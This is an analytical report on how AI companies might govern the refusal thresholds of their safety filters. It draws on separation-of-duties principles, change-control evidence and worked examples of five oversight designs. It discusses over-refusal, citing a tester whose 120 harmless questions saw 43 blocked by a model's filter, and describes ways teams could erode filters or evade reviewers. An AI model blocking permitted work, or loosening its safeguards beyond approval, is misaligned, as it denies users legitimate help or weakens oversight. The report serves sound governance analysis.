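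OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information (*OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, CBS News, 2026). *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company called the violations a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing the three for raising safety concerns. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't disclose details or connect the dismissals with METR or the break-in.

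In an open letter on October 8, the three denied wrongdoing and said they had not leaked concerns about Astra to the press. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him verbally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which had been his job. Wang said the company told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department hadn't. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) summarised their accusation as OpenAI putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

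Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Korbak may have told METR something that he considered part of his job but his managers considered a breach of the rules. Companies need to enforce confidentiality, and one that couldn't trust its staff with secrets would be even less willing to let outsiders in. But a vague rule about what employees may tell an assessor gives managers a lot of discretion over whom to punish.

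The dismissals could discourage other employees whatever the true reason was. An engineer who thought a test result was misleading and wanted to tell an assessor wouldn't know exactly what Korbak did, so the safest choice would be to say nothing. The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", though the researchers had an obvious interest in presenting the case that way. A clear written list of what staff may discuss with assessors would help both sides, and so would a rule that someone outside management must review the dismissal of any employee who works with assessors.

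The three also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR or to limit what auditors could see. OpenAI hasn't ended that work, since METR was one of the four organisations it chose in November. Whether it used the case to limit auditors' access is harder to judge. The pilots allow less contact with employees than Altman's promise had suggested, but OpenAI might have set the same limits even if it hadn't dismissed anyone.

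Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that the case shows that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. METR's role in the Hugging Face investigation is a partial exception, but OpenAI chose METR, and one of the people it dismissed was METR's contact. In American accounting, an auditor who loses access to a key employee can refuse to approve the accounts. A listed company can't easily do without that approval, whereas an AI company can release a model without any assessor's approval.

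## Separation of duties in security engineering

An outside assessor can criticise a loose filter but usually can't stop a company from using it. However, a company can set up its software to block any change to a filter until a second person approves it. Security engineers have worked on rules like this since the 1970s.

### Two keys

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems. One, which they credit to Roger Needham, is that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one. Different people or organisations can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock. Banks use two keys for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces use the same idea for nuclear weapons, which fire only if two people give the correct command.

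Requiring two people to approve a change doesn't help if somebody can change who the approvers are. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an administrator who wants to know whether a user called O'Hara can read a file has to check whether O'Hara has permission, then whether O'Hara can change the permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. Suppose an AI company requires a safety engineer to approve every change to its biology filter, but lets a product manager edit the list of safety engineers. The manager can add a colleague who will approve whatever the product team wants, so the product team still controls the filter's threshold.

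Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles helps explain why people notice a strict filter sooner than a loose one. They recommend that a system refuse access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a system usually locks out somebody who should have access, and that person complains. If a system instead allows everything that no rule forbids, a mistake usually lets in somebody who should have been kept out, and nobody may notice. A public chatbot has to work the second way, because its developer can't list every harmless question in advance. Its most dangerous mistakes are therefore the ones nobody reports, as the argument for drift assumes.

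### Certifying a payment procedure

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) applied accounting practices to computer security. Armed forces mostly want computers to keep secrets, but businesses worry more about fraud and errors in their records. In the paper's model, staff can change important records only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent, and different people carry out different steps of a task.

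Suppose a company buys laboratory gloves. One employee orders them, another records the delivery, and a third runs a procedure that pays the supplier. The procedure checks that the order, delivery record and invoice agree, then takes the money from the company's account and reduces the company's debt by the same amount. Before anyone uses the procedure, a specialist has to certify that it works correctly. Under Clark and Wilson's rule, whoever certifies the procedure may not run it.

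A dishonest specialist could certify a version that skips the delivery check, but this rule stops them from using it themselves to pay a fake supplier. They would need an accomplice, or a clerk who doesn't notice that the gloves were never delivered.

At an AI company, the same rule would stop the team that runs a filter from certifying that it is good enough. That would remove the main conflict in joint ownership, as long as the product team didn't also decide how many missed attacks were acceptable.

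The rule was also awkward to enforce. Simon and Zurko (1997) point out in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* that the model didn't record who had certified each procedure, so an administrator had to remember who it was and make sure that person couldn't run it.

### Static and dynamic separation

Simon and Zurko describe several ways software can enforce separation of duties. Under static separation, nobody who is allowed to enter payments can approve them. This is simple, but they consider it unrealistic because people often have good reasons to do both jobs. Dynamic separation lets one person hold both roles but restricts how that person uses them.

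| Version | Rule | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody ever holds both roles | Payments stop if the only approver is ill |
| Dynamic, by time | Nobody uses both roles at once | Someone can enter a payment in the morning and approve it in the afternoon |
| Dynamic, by item | Nobody acts twice on the same payment | Whoever entered a payment can't correct a typing error |
| Dynamic, by history | Nobody carries out every step of the same payment | The software needs a full record of who did what |

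Separation by history is the most flexible version, and an AI company could easily apply it to a filter. An engineer could propose some changes and approve others, but not approve their own. This would stop a lone engineer from loosening the filter. It wouldn't end joint ownership, because two product engineers hoping for the same launch could keep approving each other's changes without breaking the rule.

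Static separation would prevent this if only people outside the product team could approve changes. Its rigidity also matters less for filters than for payments, since a company has a handful of filters but may make thousands of payments. The product team would still have to wait whenever the approvers were busy.

The order of the steps can matter too. Simon and Zurko give the example of a purchase that nobody should approve until its creator has filled in every blank. If an engineer can edit a filter rule after the reviewer has approved it, the approval means very little.

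### The American government's controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue from the American government's standards institute. Federal agencies have to use it, and many companies follow it voluntarily. Several of its controls could apply to a refusal threshold:

- **Separation of duties (AC-5).** The organisation lists the duties that different people should perform and sets their access to match. Security staff who control access shouldn't also control the audit records.
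- **Dual authorisation (AC-3(2) and CM-5(4)).** The system carries out certain commands or changes only if two authorised people approve.
- **Change control (CM-3).** Staff review proposed changes, explicitly consider the effects on security and privacy, and keep records. The organisation can also require security and privacy representatives on the committee that oversees changes.
- **Audited override (AC-3(10)).** People in certain roles can bypass the access rules under conditions set in advance, and the system records what they do.

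NIST made a minor update to the catalogue in August 2025 but didn't change these controls.

The catalogue leaves some choices to each organisation, including which duties to separate and which commands need two people. An AI company could therefore follow it carefully for payroll and passwords without applying either control to the refusal threshold.

The second approval also checks only that a change matches what was approved, not that the approved threshold was a good choice. For system changes, NIST expects the two people to be able to tell whether the changes are "correct implementations of approved changes". They should catch an engineer who sets the cut-off at 0.01 when the company had approved 0.001. If a product executive had approved 0.01, they would be right to let the change through.

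### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of bad changes. Adding another reviewer who also misses 10% seems to reduce the misses to 1%, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This is correct only if the two make their mistakes independently. The general formula is

share missed by both = share missed by the first × chance that the second misses what the first missed

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes, independently of each other, the pair misses 1%. If the second reviewer instead copies the first, the pair misses 10%, the same as one reviewer alone. If the second reviewer properly checks half the changes and copies the first on the rest, the pair misses 5.5%.

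| How the reviewers work | Bad changes that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1% |
| The second copies half the time | 5.5% |
| The second always copies | 10% |
| Separately, but some bad changes are hard for anyone to spot | 5% |
| Independently, but each makes less effort | 11% |

Reviewers can make the same mistakes without copying each other. In the fourth row, a fifth of bad changes are subtle, and each reviewer has an even chance of catching them but always catches the rest. Each reviewer still misses 10% of bad changes overall, but together they miss a quarter of the subtle ones, or 5% of all bad changes. Reviews of refusal thresholds are likely to have this problem. If the product team's tests leave out a new kind of attack, both reviewers will see the same reassuring results.

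In the last row, each reviewer relaxes because the other is there, and misses a third of bad changes instead of a tenth. Together they miss about 11%, slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss alone. British banks had a similar problem with their three lines of defence.

Companies can make reviewers more independent by giving them different evidence. A safety reviewer who runs a separate set of attacks could catch a bad change that the product team's tests missed. Hiding the first reviewer's opinion from the second should also help, because the second can't copy it. But it wouldn't remove a bias they share from working for the same company.

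A second reviewer also blocks more good changes. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of good changes, requiring both approvals blocks 9.75% of them. For a filter, some of the blocked changes would have let biologists do legitimate work without letting more attackers through.

### Collusion and shared managers

Two dishonest people can defeat a two-person rule by working together. To make this harder, Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs each step, and NIST recommends rotating the job of approver. If one of 20 possible approvers is a thief's accomplice, random selection sends the thief's fake payment to an honest approver 95% of the time.

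Separation of duties works against theft because most approvers are honest and honest approvers want to stop it. It helps less with a refusal threshold. If all 20 possible approvers work on the product and believe its filter is too strict, it hardly matters which of them the company picks.

A shared manager can have a similar effect on people who would otherwise disagree. Suppose a product reviewer and a safety reviewer work for the same executive. They usually work independently, and together they miss 1% of bad changes. But a fifth of bad changes arrive just before a launch, when the executive is so impatient that both reviewers approve everything. Overall, the pair misses about 21% of bad changes, nearly all of them before launches. Adding a third reviewer under the same executive would barely improve this figure.

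NIST's wording for these controls mentions separate individuals and roles but doesn't require separate managers. Saltzer and Schroeder's idea of giving the keys to different organisations would be stronger. Within one company, the nearest equivalent is a safety reviewer whose pay and promotion don't depend on the product executive.

### Emergencies

A two-person rule can be dangerous when there is no time to find the second person. NIST tells organisations to consider this risk and gives a threat to human life as a reason for an override. For example, if a faulty update to a chemistry filter starts blocking doctors at a poisons centre on a Sunday night, one engineer should be able to restore the old filter at once, with a record for somebody else to examine on Monday.

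Staff can also use an override to avoid waiting for a slow reviewer, and a company that used its override every week would mostly not be following its two-person rule. NIST lets each organisation define its own emergencies, so a company could count an angry customer or a launch deadline as one. It would be safer to limit overrides to restoring a version that reviewers had already approved, and to cancel them automatically after a day unless a second person agrees.

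In a review of British financial firms, emergency technology changes led to incidents about as often as all changes did (1.5% compared with 1.6%), according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The regulator thought staff might be more alert to risk in an emergency. But those staff could usually see quickly whether a repair had worked, whereas an engineer who loosens a biology filter in a hurry may never find out whether the change went wrong.

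### Boards that almost always approve

The British figures come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which analysed more than a million changes firms made in 2019. Many firms send major changes to a change advisory board, a committee that can approve or reject them. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021) reports that these boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed. In some firms the board had not rejected any changes, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021).

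A 90% approval rate doesn't prove that a board is rubber-stamping. Pinsent Masons reports that 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, so most proposals probably deserved approval. Suppose boards approve 900 of 1,000 major changes, and 34 of those approved cause incidents. If 50 of the 100 rejected changes would also have caused incidents, the boards caught 50 of the 84 bad changes. Boards that rejected 100 changes at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about four bad ones.

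A board that rejects nothing for a year is harder to defend, though it might persuade staff to fix or withdraw bad proposals before it votes. The FCA suggested that boards might really be doing "flight control", or coordinating changes so that they don't collide. Most firms told the FCA they were confident they could assess the risks of major changes. The law firm Osborne Clarke thinks these answers were probably too positive, given the FCA's other findings.

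An AI company could test its reviewers directly by occasionally submitting a filter change that it knows is bad. If the reviewers approve eight out of ten such changes, they are missing most of the bad changes in the test, a serious problem that their overall approval rate could not reveal.

### Does outside approval prevent failures?

Many software engineers think that requiring approval from outside the team does more harm than good. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed four years of surveys of people who build and run software. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released changes more slowly and less often, and took longer to recover from failures, but their changes were no less likely to fail. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes this finding and concludes that such boards mostly do more harm than good.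 Octopus Deploy sells software for releasing changes, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

DORA is a research programme that Forsgren co-founded and Google now owns. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports a similar result from a 2019 survey and explains that slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault, a release with 50 changes has a 64% chance of containing at least one. The total number of faults may be no higher, but each failure is harder to repair because staff must work out which of the 50 changes caused it.

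DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests to catch mistakes early. It argues that this satisfies separation of duties and that distant reviewers may not understand what they are approving. This is good advice for ordinary bugs, because a colleague who knows the program is more likely to spot a mistake and has no reason to want it there. But when a change loosens a refusal threshold, a colleague on the product team may read the filter rule just as well and also want the change approved.

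DORA still recommends that boards weigh in on "business decisions that require a trade-off", such as launching sooner at greater risk to the business. Setting a refusal threshold is such a decision. An AI company could follow DORA's advice by letting engineers review each other's code and sending threshold changes to somebody more independent.

The survey evidence also has limits. Respondents may not know their team's true failure rate, and a correlation doesn't show what caused it. Octopus Deploy notes that some companies create boards after a series of failures. Suppose the boards cut those companies' failure rate from 20% to 15%, the same as at companies that never needed a board. A survey would then find no difference between companies with and without boards, although the boards had prevented a quarter of the failures.

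Other evidence is more favourable to some kinds of control. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management was associated with more reliable systems, but that sending every change to a board regardless of risk was not. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* presents the FCA's findings alongside *Accelerate* as evidence that boards are ineffective. But the FCA also found that a smaller proportion of changes caused incidents at firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old, and that firms that released changes frequently had better results, as DORA's research would predict. These are also correlations, though the FCA had data on individual changes and incidents as well as firms' opinions.

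The surveys' biggest limitation for refusal thresholds is how they define failure. They count a software change as a failure if it breaks the service or needs an urgent repair. A filter change that gives poisoners better answers breaks nothing and may even reduce complaints. The research gives AI companies a good reason to keep approval fast, but it provides almost no evidence about whether outside reviewers would catch a threshold that was too loose.

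### Google's error budget

Google handles a similar conflict by agreeing in advance how much failure to accept. Its developers want to release features quickly, while its reliability engineers are responsible for preventing breakdowns and often prefer fewer changes. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes the "error budget" the two groups share. Product managers set a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully each quarter, and a monitoring system counts the failures.

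If a service receives a billion requests in a quarter, a 99.9% target gives it a budget of a million failures. A faulty release that breaks 200,000 requests uses up a fifth of it. While some of the budget remains, the developers can keep releasing new features, even if the reliability engineers are nervous. When the budget runs out, they release only urgent repairs until the service is reliable enough again.

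The two sides then have to argue about the target only once, not at every release. Developers also have a reason to test their work, because a careless release this week could delay a more important one next month. The arrangement is close to joint ownership because the product side sets the target. It can work because users notice an unreliable service and may leave, so the product manager feels much of the harm from setting the target too low.

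An error budget works only if failures are frequent enough to reveal a change in the risk. If Google's failures double from one million to two million, the monitoring system will show it quickly. Suppose instead that an AI model's filter allows one serious attack every ten years on average. The company then has about a 90% chance of a year without an attack. If a looser filter makes attacks five times as frequent, the chance is still about 61%, so the company could learn very little from a year without an attack about which filter it had.

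The company must also be able to count the failures. A request that crashes usually leaves an error in a log, but a monitoring system that counts errors will record a harmful answer as a success. The company could search its logs for harmful answers, but it would need another filter or human reviewers to recognise them, and these might miss the same attacks that the original filter missed.

Finally, the failures have to be tolerable. Someone whose search fails can try again a second later, so Google can reasonably accept a million failed requests in exchange for faster improvements. An AI company can't responsibly set a budget of one epidemic a decade and loosen its filter until that budget is used up. Wrong refusals suit a budget better because they are common, fairly easy to sample and rarely disastrous.

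## Ways to divide the work inside an AI company, and their costs

A budget is one way an AI company can settle an argument about its filter. This section applies five designs to the same invented request, because a design can work well for one kind of change and fail badly for another.

### A request one week before launch

An AI company will release a new model in a week. Its biology filter is the strict one from the million-request example, so it misses 5 of every 100 harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones per million. Researchers who tried an early version are angry. The product team asks for two changes:

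- **A new rule** would let the model answer routine questions, such as what a lab result means. In each million requests it would free 1,500 harmless ones and let through 1 more harmful one.
- **A higher cut-off** would free another 3,000 harmless requests and let through 14 more harmful ones.

If a harmful answer does 999 times as much harm as a harmless one does good, the company should accept the new rule and reject the higher cut-off. Counting the good done by one harmless answer as one unit, the new rule does 1,500 units of good and 999 of harm, while the higher cut-off does 3,000 units of good and about 14,000 of harm. But the product team presents both changes as a single fix for over-refusal, and all the frustrated researchers it cites are real.

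Nobody at the company knows these figures exactly. A test with 200 attacks would easily expose the higher cut-off, which should cause about 28 extra misses. The new rule is harder to judge. It is worthwhile only if it lets through fewer than about 1.5 extra harmful requests per hundred. The same test should show about two extra misses, which could also happen if the true rate were three per hundred. The company would need roughly 2,000 varied attacks to be fairly sure. With a week left, the decision may depend on whether the product team has to prove the rule safe or someone else has to prove it unsafe.

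| Design | Evidence needed | Who can say no | What the company logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ownership with a limit fixed in advance | Catch rate on hidden attacks | Nobody, if the filter passes | Test results and changes to the limit |
| Joint engineering, separate owner of the cut-off | Misses and wrong blocks at several settings | The owner | The settings offered and the one chosen |
| Separate reviewer with a veto | The product team's case and the reviewer's own tests | The reviewer | Approvals, refusals and repeated requests |
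| Budgets for wrong refusals and estimated misses | Running estimates of both | Whoever keeps the accounts, once a budget runs out | Both balances and any change to the budgets |
| Approval by the board or an outside body | A written safety argument | The directors or the outside body | The vote and the reasons |

The product team makes the proposal in every design except joint engineering, where product and safety engineers make it together.

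### A limit fixed in advance

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose pairing each measure of danger with a measure of protection. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking test needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. They would set most of these limits before the final training run, when no release date is pressing.

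If the company has promised that its filter will catch at least 94% of a hidden set of attacks, the product team can adopt the new rule that afternoon but can't raise the cut-off. No other design leads to the right answer so quickly. If the minimum were 90%, the team could raise the cut-off part of the way, and it would have a strong incentive to raise it as far as the minimum allowed.

A fixed limit also goes out of date. If the next model makes each missed request twice as harmful, the filter must catch 97% of attacks to keep expected harm the same. Campos and colleagues address this by pairing each level of danger with a required level of protection, so that the requirement rises with the danger.

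Tests also become outdated. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is a good reason to let staff update the attacks. But if the new attacks are harder, the same filter will score lower, and the company will have to debate the limit again.

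The limit is also weak if it is easy to change. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" hacking ability led it to pause some work on Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, but the company can relax its requirements if a rival's safeguards are weaker. If the product team in the example can change the 94% figure, it still has full control of the threshold.

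### A separate owner of the cut-off

Under joint engineering, product and safety engineers build the filter together. They offer the owner of the cut-off several settings, with estimates of the misses and wrong blocks each would produce. If the new rule adds few errors but the higher cut-off adds many, the owner can see this and accept only the rule. For this to work, the company must also prevent anyone else from editing the setting. Anthropic planned in 2024 to require several people's approval for access to its models' weights, and a similar control could protect a filter.

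This design fails if the owner controls only the cut-off. The engineers could widen the definition of a "routine question" to include questions about toxins, and dangerous requests would get through without any change to the cut-off. The owner therefore also has to approve the written rules, which takes much more time and some knowledge of biology.

### A veto

A reviewer with a veto, like a drug factory's quality unit, can stop a change but doesn't design it. The reviewer should refuse the combined package, because the higher cut-off does far more harm than the new rule does good. The researchers then lose the new rule too, unless the product team separates the two changes. With a week left, the team may prefer to gamble that the reviewer won't refuse a package supported by so many sympathetic cases.

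A product team can also get past a reviewer's veto by repeating its request. Suppose the reviewer wrongly approves a bad change 10% of the time, and the team makes the same bad request every month. The chance of at least one approval within a year is about 72%. Once the team has a looser filter, it has no reason to ask anyone to tighten it again. The company could require new evidence with each repeated request and make every loosening expire after three months unless the reviewer renews it. It should also forbid managers from taking a refused request to someone else, a practice that the rules for empowered officials at arms exporters don't clearly prevent.

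### Two budgets

Suppose the company allows 4,000 wrong refusals per million requests and 6 misses per 100 test attacks. The current filter exceeds the first limit, so the safety team can't refuse to change it. The new rule would lower wrong refusals to 3,500 and raise misses to 6, which meets both limits. The higher cut-off would exceed the limit on misses. This is the only one of the five designs that requires the people guarding against misuse to address over-refusal.

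If the budget for wrong refusals were 1,000, no setting of this filter would satisfy both budgets. The company would then need a better filter, exemptions for verified researchers or a later launch. It should decide beforehand which budget it would relax, because a team facing a deadline will usually find reasons to choose the one whose victims it can't see. For biological weapons, the company should relax the budget for wrong refusals.

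Google's error budgets count real failures, but this company can only estimate its misses. Campos and colleagues suggest counting successful jailbreaks each month. That count includes only the jailbreaks the company notices, so a company that monitored less would appear safer.

### The board or an outside body

A week is too short for most boards and outside reviewers. Anthropic's policy is to ask the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. On that schedule, the company in the example would have to either delay the launch or release the model with the strict filter and loosen it later. Anthropic took the second course with Fable 5.

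A board is better suited to approving the 94% minimum, or appointing the owner of the cut-off, than to judging individual changes. Directors who received every request would see dozens of technical proposals a year and would mostly follow their staff's advice.

An outside body would depend less on the company, but it would need agreed standards and the power to delay a launch. OpenAI supports two California bills that could help with the standards: SB 813, on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors.

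### Models that only employees use

The conflict can be worse when a company keeps a model for its own staff. Researchers who want the model's help with their work may also decide whether it is safe enough to use. Outsiders can't test it and may not know it exists.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), proposes dividing this decision between two groups. An internal team would test the model, apply restrictions and report its findings to an independent board. The board would decide whether staff may use the model, who gets access and for what. It could inspect usage records, audit permissions and consult outside experts. The report suggests full access for some security-cleared staff, such as security researchers, and limited or no access for product and sales staff. In the worked case, a product manager who wanted to compare filter settings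 wouldn't automatically get an unfiltered version.

Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts to employees as board members because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. For models that affect national security, government officials could fill the role. But Stix and colleagues warn that management may be able to overrule or disband an outside board. They cite OpenAI's earlier board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

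OpenAI has since added some internal controls. It says that models like GPT-6 Astra must go through an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff can use them. The evaluation can block internal use, so it works like a limit fixed in advance. The company also monitors everything those models do internally, including their written reasoning.

### The case for keeping the work together

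Dividing the work between teams always makes it harder for people to share what they know. Product staff talk to biologists regularly and know which harmless questions sound alarming. An anonymous tester, seconds0, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and found that its filter blocked 43. It blocked all 15 high-school biology questions but only 11 of the 15 on virology. With so few questions, the difference between those two subjects could be chance, but blocking every school question was plainly a mistake, and someone who often heard from teachers would have spotted it quickly.

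Joint teams can also build better filters. Among Anthropic's published designs, the one that needs the least compute and appears to be the most secure uses signals from inside the main model, so the people who built it needed close access to that model. A safety department that received only finished products would have had trouble inventing it. Anthropic's August rewrite took several weeks, and the biologists would have waited longer if every draft had gone back and forth between two departments.

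Speed also matters for security. When somebody finds a universal jailbreak, the engineers who know the filter best should start repairing it immediately, because waiting for a committee would leave the company less safe in the meantime.

These are strong reasons to build the filter together, but they aren't reasons to let the builders choose how much danger to accept. Even an engineer who knows exactly how many poisoners each setting would miss may have no special claim to decide how many misses are acceptable. The company can keep one engineering team and give the final choice to somebody else, as in the design with a separate owner. It can also let engineers tighten the filter immediately and require approval only for loosening it.

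### Deciding apart when the builders supply the evidence

The separate owner still depends on what the engineers report. Suppose the loosened filter catches 80% of attacks, and the engineers try ten different test sets of 100 attacks each. The best result will be about 86% by chance alone. If the engineers sincerely think the other nine sets were badly designed, they may report only that one. The owner would then see a reassuring figure even though nobody had faked it.

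The owner can prevent this by keeping a hidden set of attacks and having someone else run the test. Testing may need only two or three people, far fewer than a second engineering team. The owner should also be able to question any engineer directly. Campos and colleagues warn that managers have reasons to report good news and withhold bad news. If three managers in a chain each pass on 70% of the bad news they receive, only about a third of it reaches the top.

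Even when separate teams own usefulness and refusal thresholds, the chief executive is responsible for the whole company's success and can overrule or replace the owner of the thresholds. The separation is still more than cosmetic, because it changes what the chief executive has to do to get a looser filter. When one team owns both, a remark about disappointing sales may be enough. With a separate owner, the chief executive has to overrule a named person who has written down an objection. If the launch must also wait until the board has heard about the override, a chief executive with a weak case will often decide that the change isn't worth the trouble.

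This protection disappears if the chief executive chooses an owner who never objects. The board should therefore appoint the owner, approve any dismissal and set the owner's pay. The directors also want the company to succeed, so an outside assessor who sees the overrides would still be useful.

### Pay and careers

The owner of the cut-off shouldn't earn a bonus for usage, launch dates or a low number of incidents. A fixed salary avoids rewarding either kind of mistake, though the experiments on auditors and negotiators suggest that it won't remove the bias of working for the company. Shares are harder to deal with, because if the owner of the cut-off holds $2 million of them, a delayed launch that cuts the price by 5% loses that person $100,000. The company could pay in cash instead, but it would have to pay a lot to attract somebody whose colleagues are becoming rich from their shares.

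Career protection may matter more than pay. A single term of three or four years would spare the owner the worry about reappointment that members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may have. But an owner who expected to return to the product team might still avoid annoying a future manager, so the company should promise a job of equal rank elsewhere.

Rules against retaliation for reporting breaches don't cover disagreement over changes the rules allow. Anthropic promises to protect employees who report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it gives the board quarterly updates on these reports. Since February 2026, staff have also been able to make informal inquiries about possible violations. But if a manager loosens a filter within the rules, an engineer who thinks the new setting is dangerous has no breach to report. The company would also need to protect honest disagreement,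 for example by letting any engineer attach a signed objection to a proposed change.

### Appeals against refusals

A separate owner could easily become too strict, so wrongly blocked users need a way to complain to someone who can act. They first have to know that the company has restricted them. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it included hidden safeguards that limited the model's help with developing advanced AI. In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company said that visible safeguards take longer to build because they must withstand probing by attackers, and that hidden ones could be narrower, with "very few false positives". Fortune (2026) reports that AI safety experts who usually side with the company joined the protests. Anthropic apologised, made the safeguards visible and warned that users might see more wrong refusals as a result. It was right to apologise, because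 researchers can't appeal against a restriction if they mistake it for a bad answer.

Handling appeals need not take much staff time. If a million requests led to 5,000 wrong blocks and 2% of the people affected appealed, reviewers would need about 17 hours at ten minutes per case. An attacker could also appeal to learn where the filter's threshold is, so reviewers should fix mistakes without explaining in detail what triggered the filter.

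It also matters who receives complaints about refusals. In announcing Fable 5.1, Anthropic listed safeguards alongside price and data retention as subjects of customer feedback. That grouping is natural for a product announcement, but price concerns only the company and its customers, while refusals can also affect other people's safety. Complaints about them should therefore also go to whoever owns the refusal threshold, who can weigh them against the danger.

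Even if many appeals succeed, the company shouldn't loosen the filter for everybody. Suppose 300 researchers account for most of the 3,000 harmless requests that the higher cut-off would let through. The company could check those 300 people and leave the public cut-off alone. Anthropic described in 2025 how it did this by hand, checking whether an organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and protected its information. Life scientists can now apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In the worked case, nobody could check 300 people in a week, so some researchers would still be unhappy on launch day. But that problem is temporary, and a looser filter would endanger far more people.

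### Small companies

A company with twelve employees can't give every decision to a separate team, but it can fix a limit in advance, which requires only a test and a promise to keep to the limit. An employee with no product to launch, perhaps the head of security, could take charge of the refusal threshold, working on it a few hours a month. Several small companies could also share an outside reviewer, as long as no single company could dismiss the reviewer.

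Some small companies should leave the refusal threshold to a larger developer. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend that an organisation take on the risks it is much better placed to manage than others in the supply chain. For example, a company that builds a study app on a larger developer's model can leave that developer's biology filter in place. A small company that trains its own highly capable model must set the threshold itself. If it can afford the training but not an independent reviewer, it should limit who can use the model until it can afford one.

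### Measures of drift

The log of threshold changes suggested earlier would show most directly whether limits were drifting. Each entry should also include the options staff considered and why they chose one, as Barrett and colleagues recommend for safeguards generally. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk might no longer hold. For a filter, one might be "somebody finds a universal jailbreak". With an entry like this, staff know when they must reconsider a decision, even if they would rather not.

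A reader can also infer from the log how much weight a company gives to harm. A change that lets the model answer 3,000 more harmless requests and 3 more harmful ones is worthwhile only if the harm from one harmful answer is less than 1,000 times the benefit of one harmless answer. The table applies the same calculation to three invented approvals.

| Month | Harmless requests freed | Extra harmful requests let through | Highest cost of a harmful answer that justifies the change |
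|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3,000 | 3 | 1,000 |
| June | 3,000 | 5 | 600 |
| November | 4,500 | 15 | 300 |

Each approval might look reasonable by itself, but if nobody has found evidence that harmful answers have become less dangerous, the company has become much more willing to accept harm. Refused changes can be checked for the opposite problem. An owner who refuses the new rule in the worked case, which would allow 1,500 more harmless requests for one extra harmful answer, is treating that harmful answer as at least as bad as 1,500 wrongly refused requests. If owners often refused such changes, the filter would be drifting towards excessive caution.

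If a chief executive overrules the owner four times in a year, always to loosen the filter, the board should ask why. A year without overrides is harder to interpret, because the owner may have stopped objecting. Decision times are also a useful measure. If requests to loosen the filter get an answer in three days and requests to tighten it take three weeks, the product side probably has more influence than it has on the organisation chart.

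Blind re-scoring can test the quality of the decisions. The company could take 40 old requests, remove the names, dates and outcomes, and give new reviewers only the evidence available at the time. Suppose they disagree with 8 of the 20 approvals granted just before a launch, but only 2 of the 20 granted at other times. That difference would justify a closer look, though it wouldn't prove that deadlines caused it, because hard cases may cluster before launches. Some of the new reviewers should come from outside the company, since employees may share the original reviewers' bias.

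The company also needs a standard of comparison that stays the same when its rules change. Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance found that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed testing. The reason was sensible, but the change also made the rule easier to obey, so a better compliance record afterwards wouldn't show better testing. Anthropic's yearly outside review also checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. A company could keep one hidden set of attacks unchanged for several years and test every version of its filter on it, alongside newer attacks. It could then compare each version with the one it used two years earlier, as well as with last month's.

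The company should publish its estimates of misses and wrong refusals together. Anyone with 120 exam questions can count wrong refusals, as seconds0 did, but counting misses requires dangerous questions and experts to judge the answers. If outsiders can measure only wrong refusals, the public will mostly press the company to refuse less.
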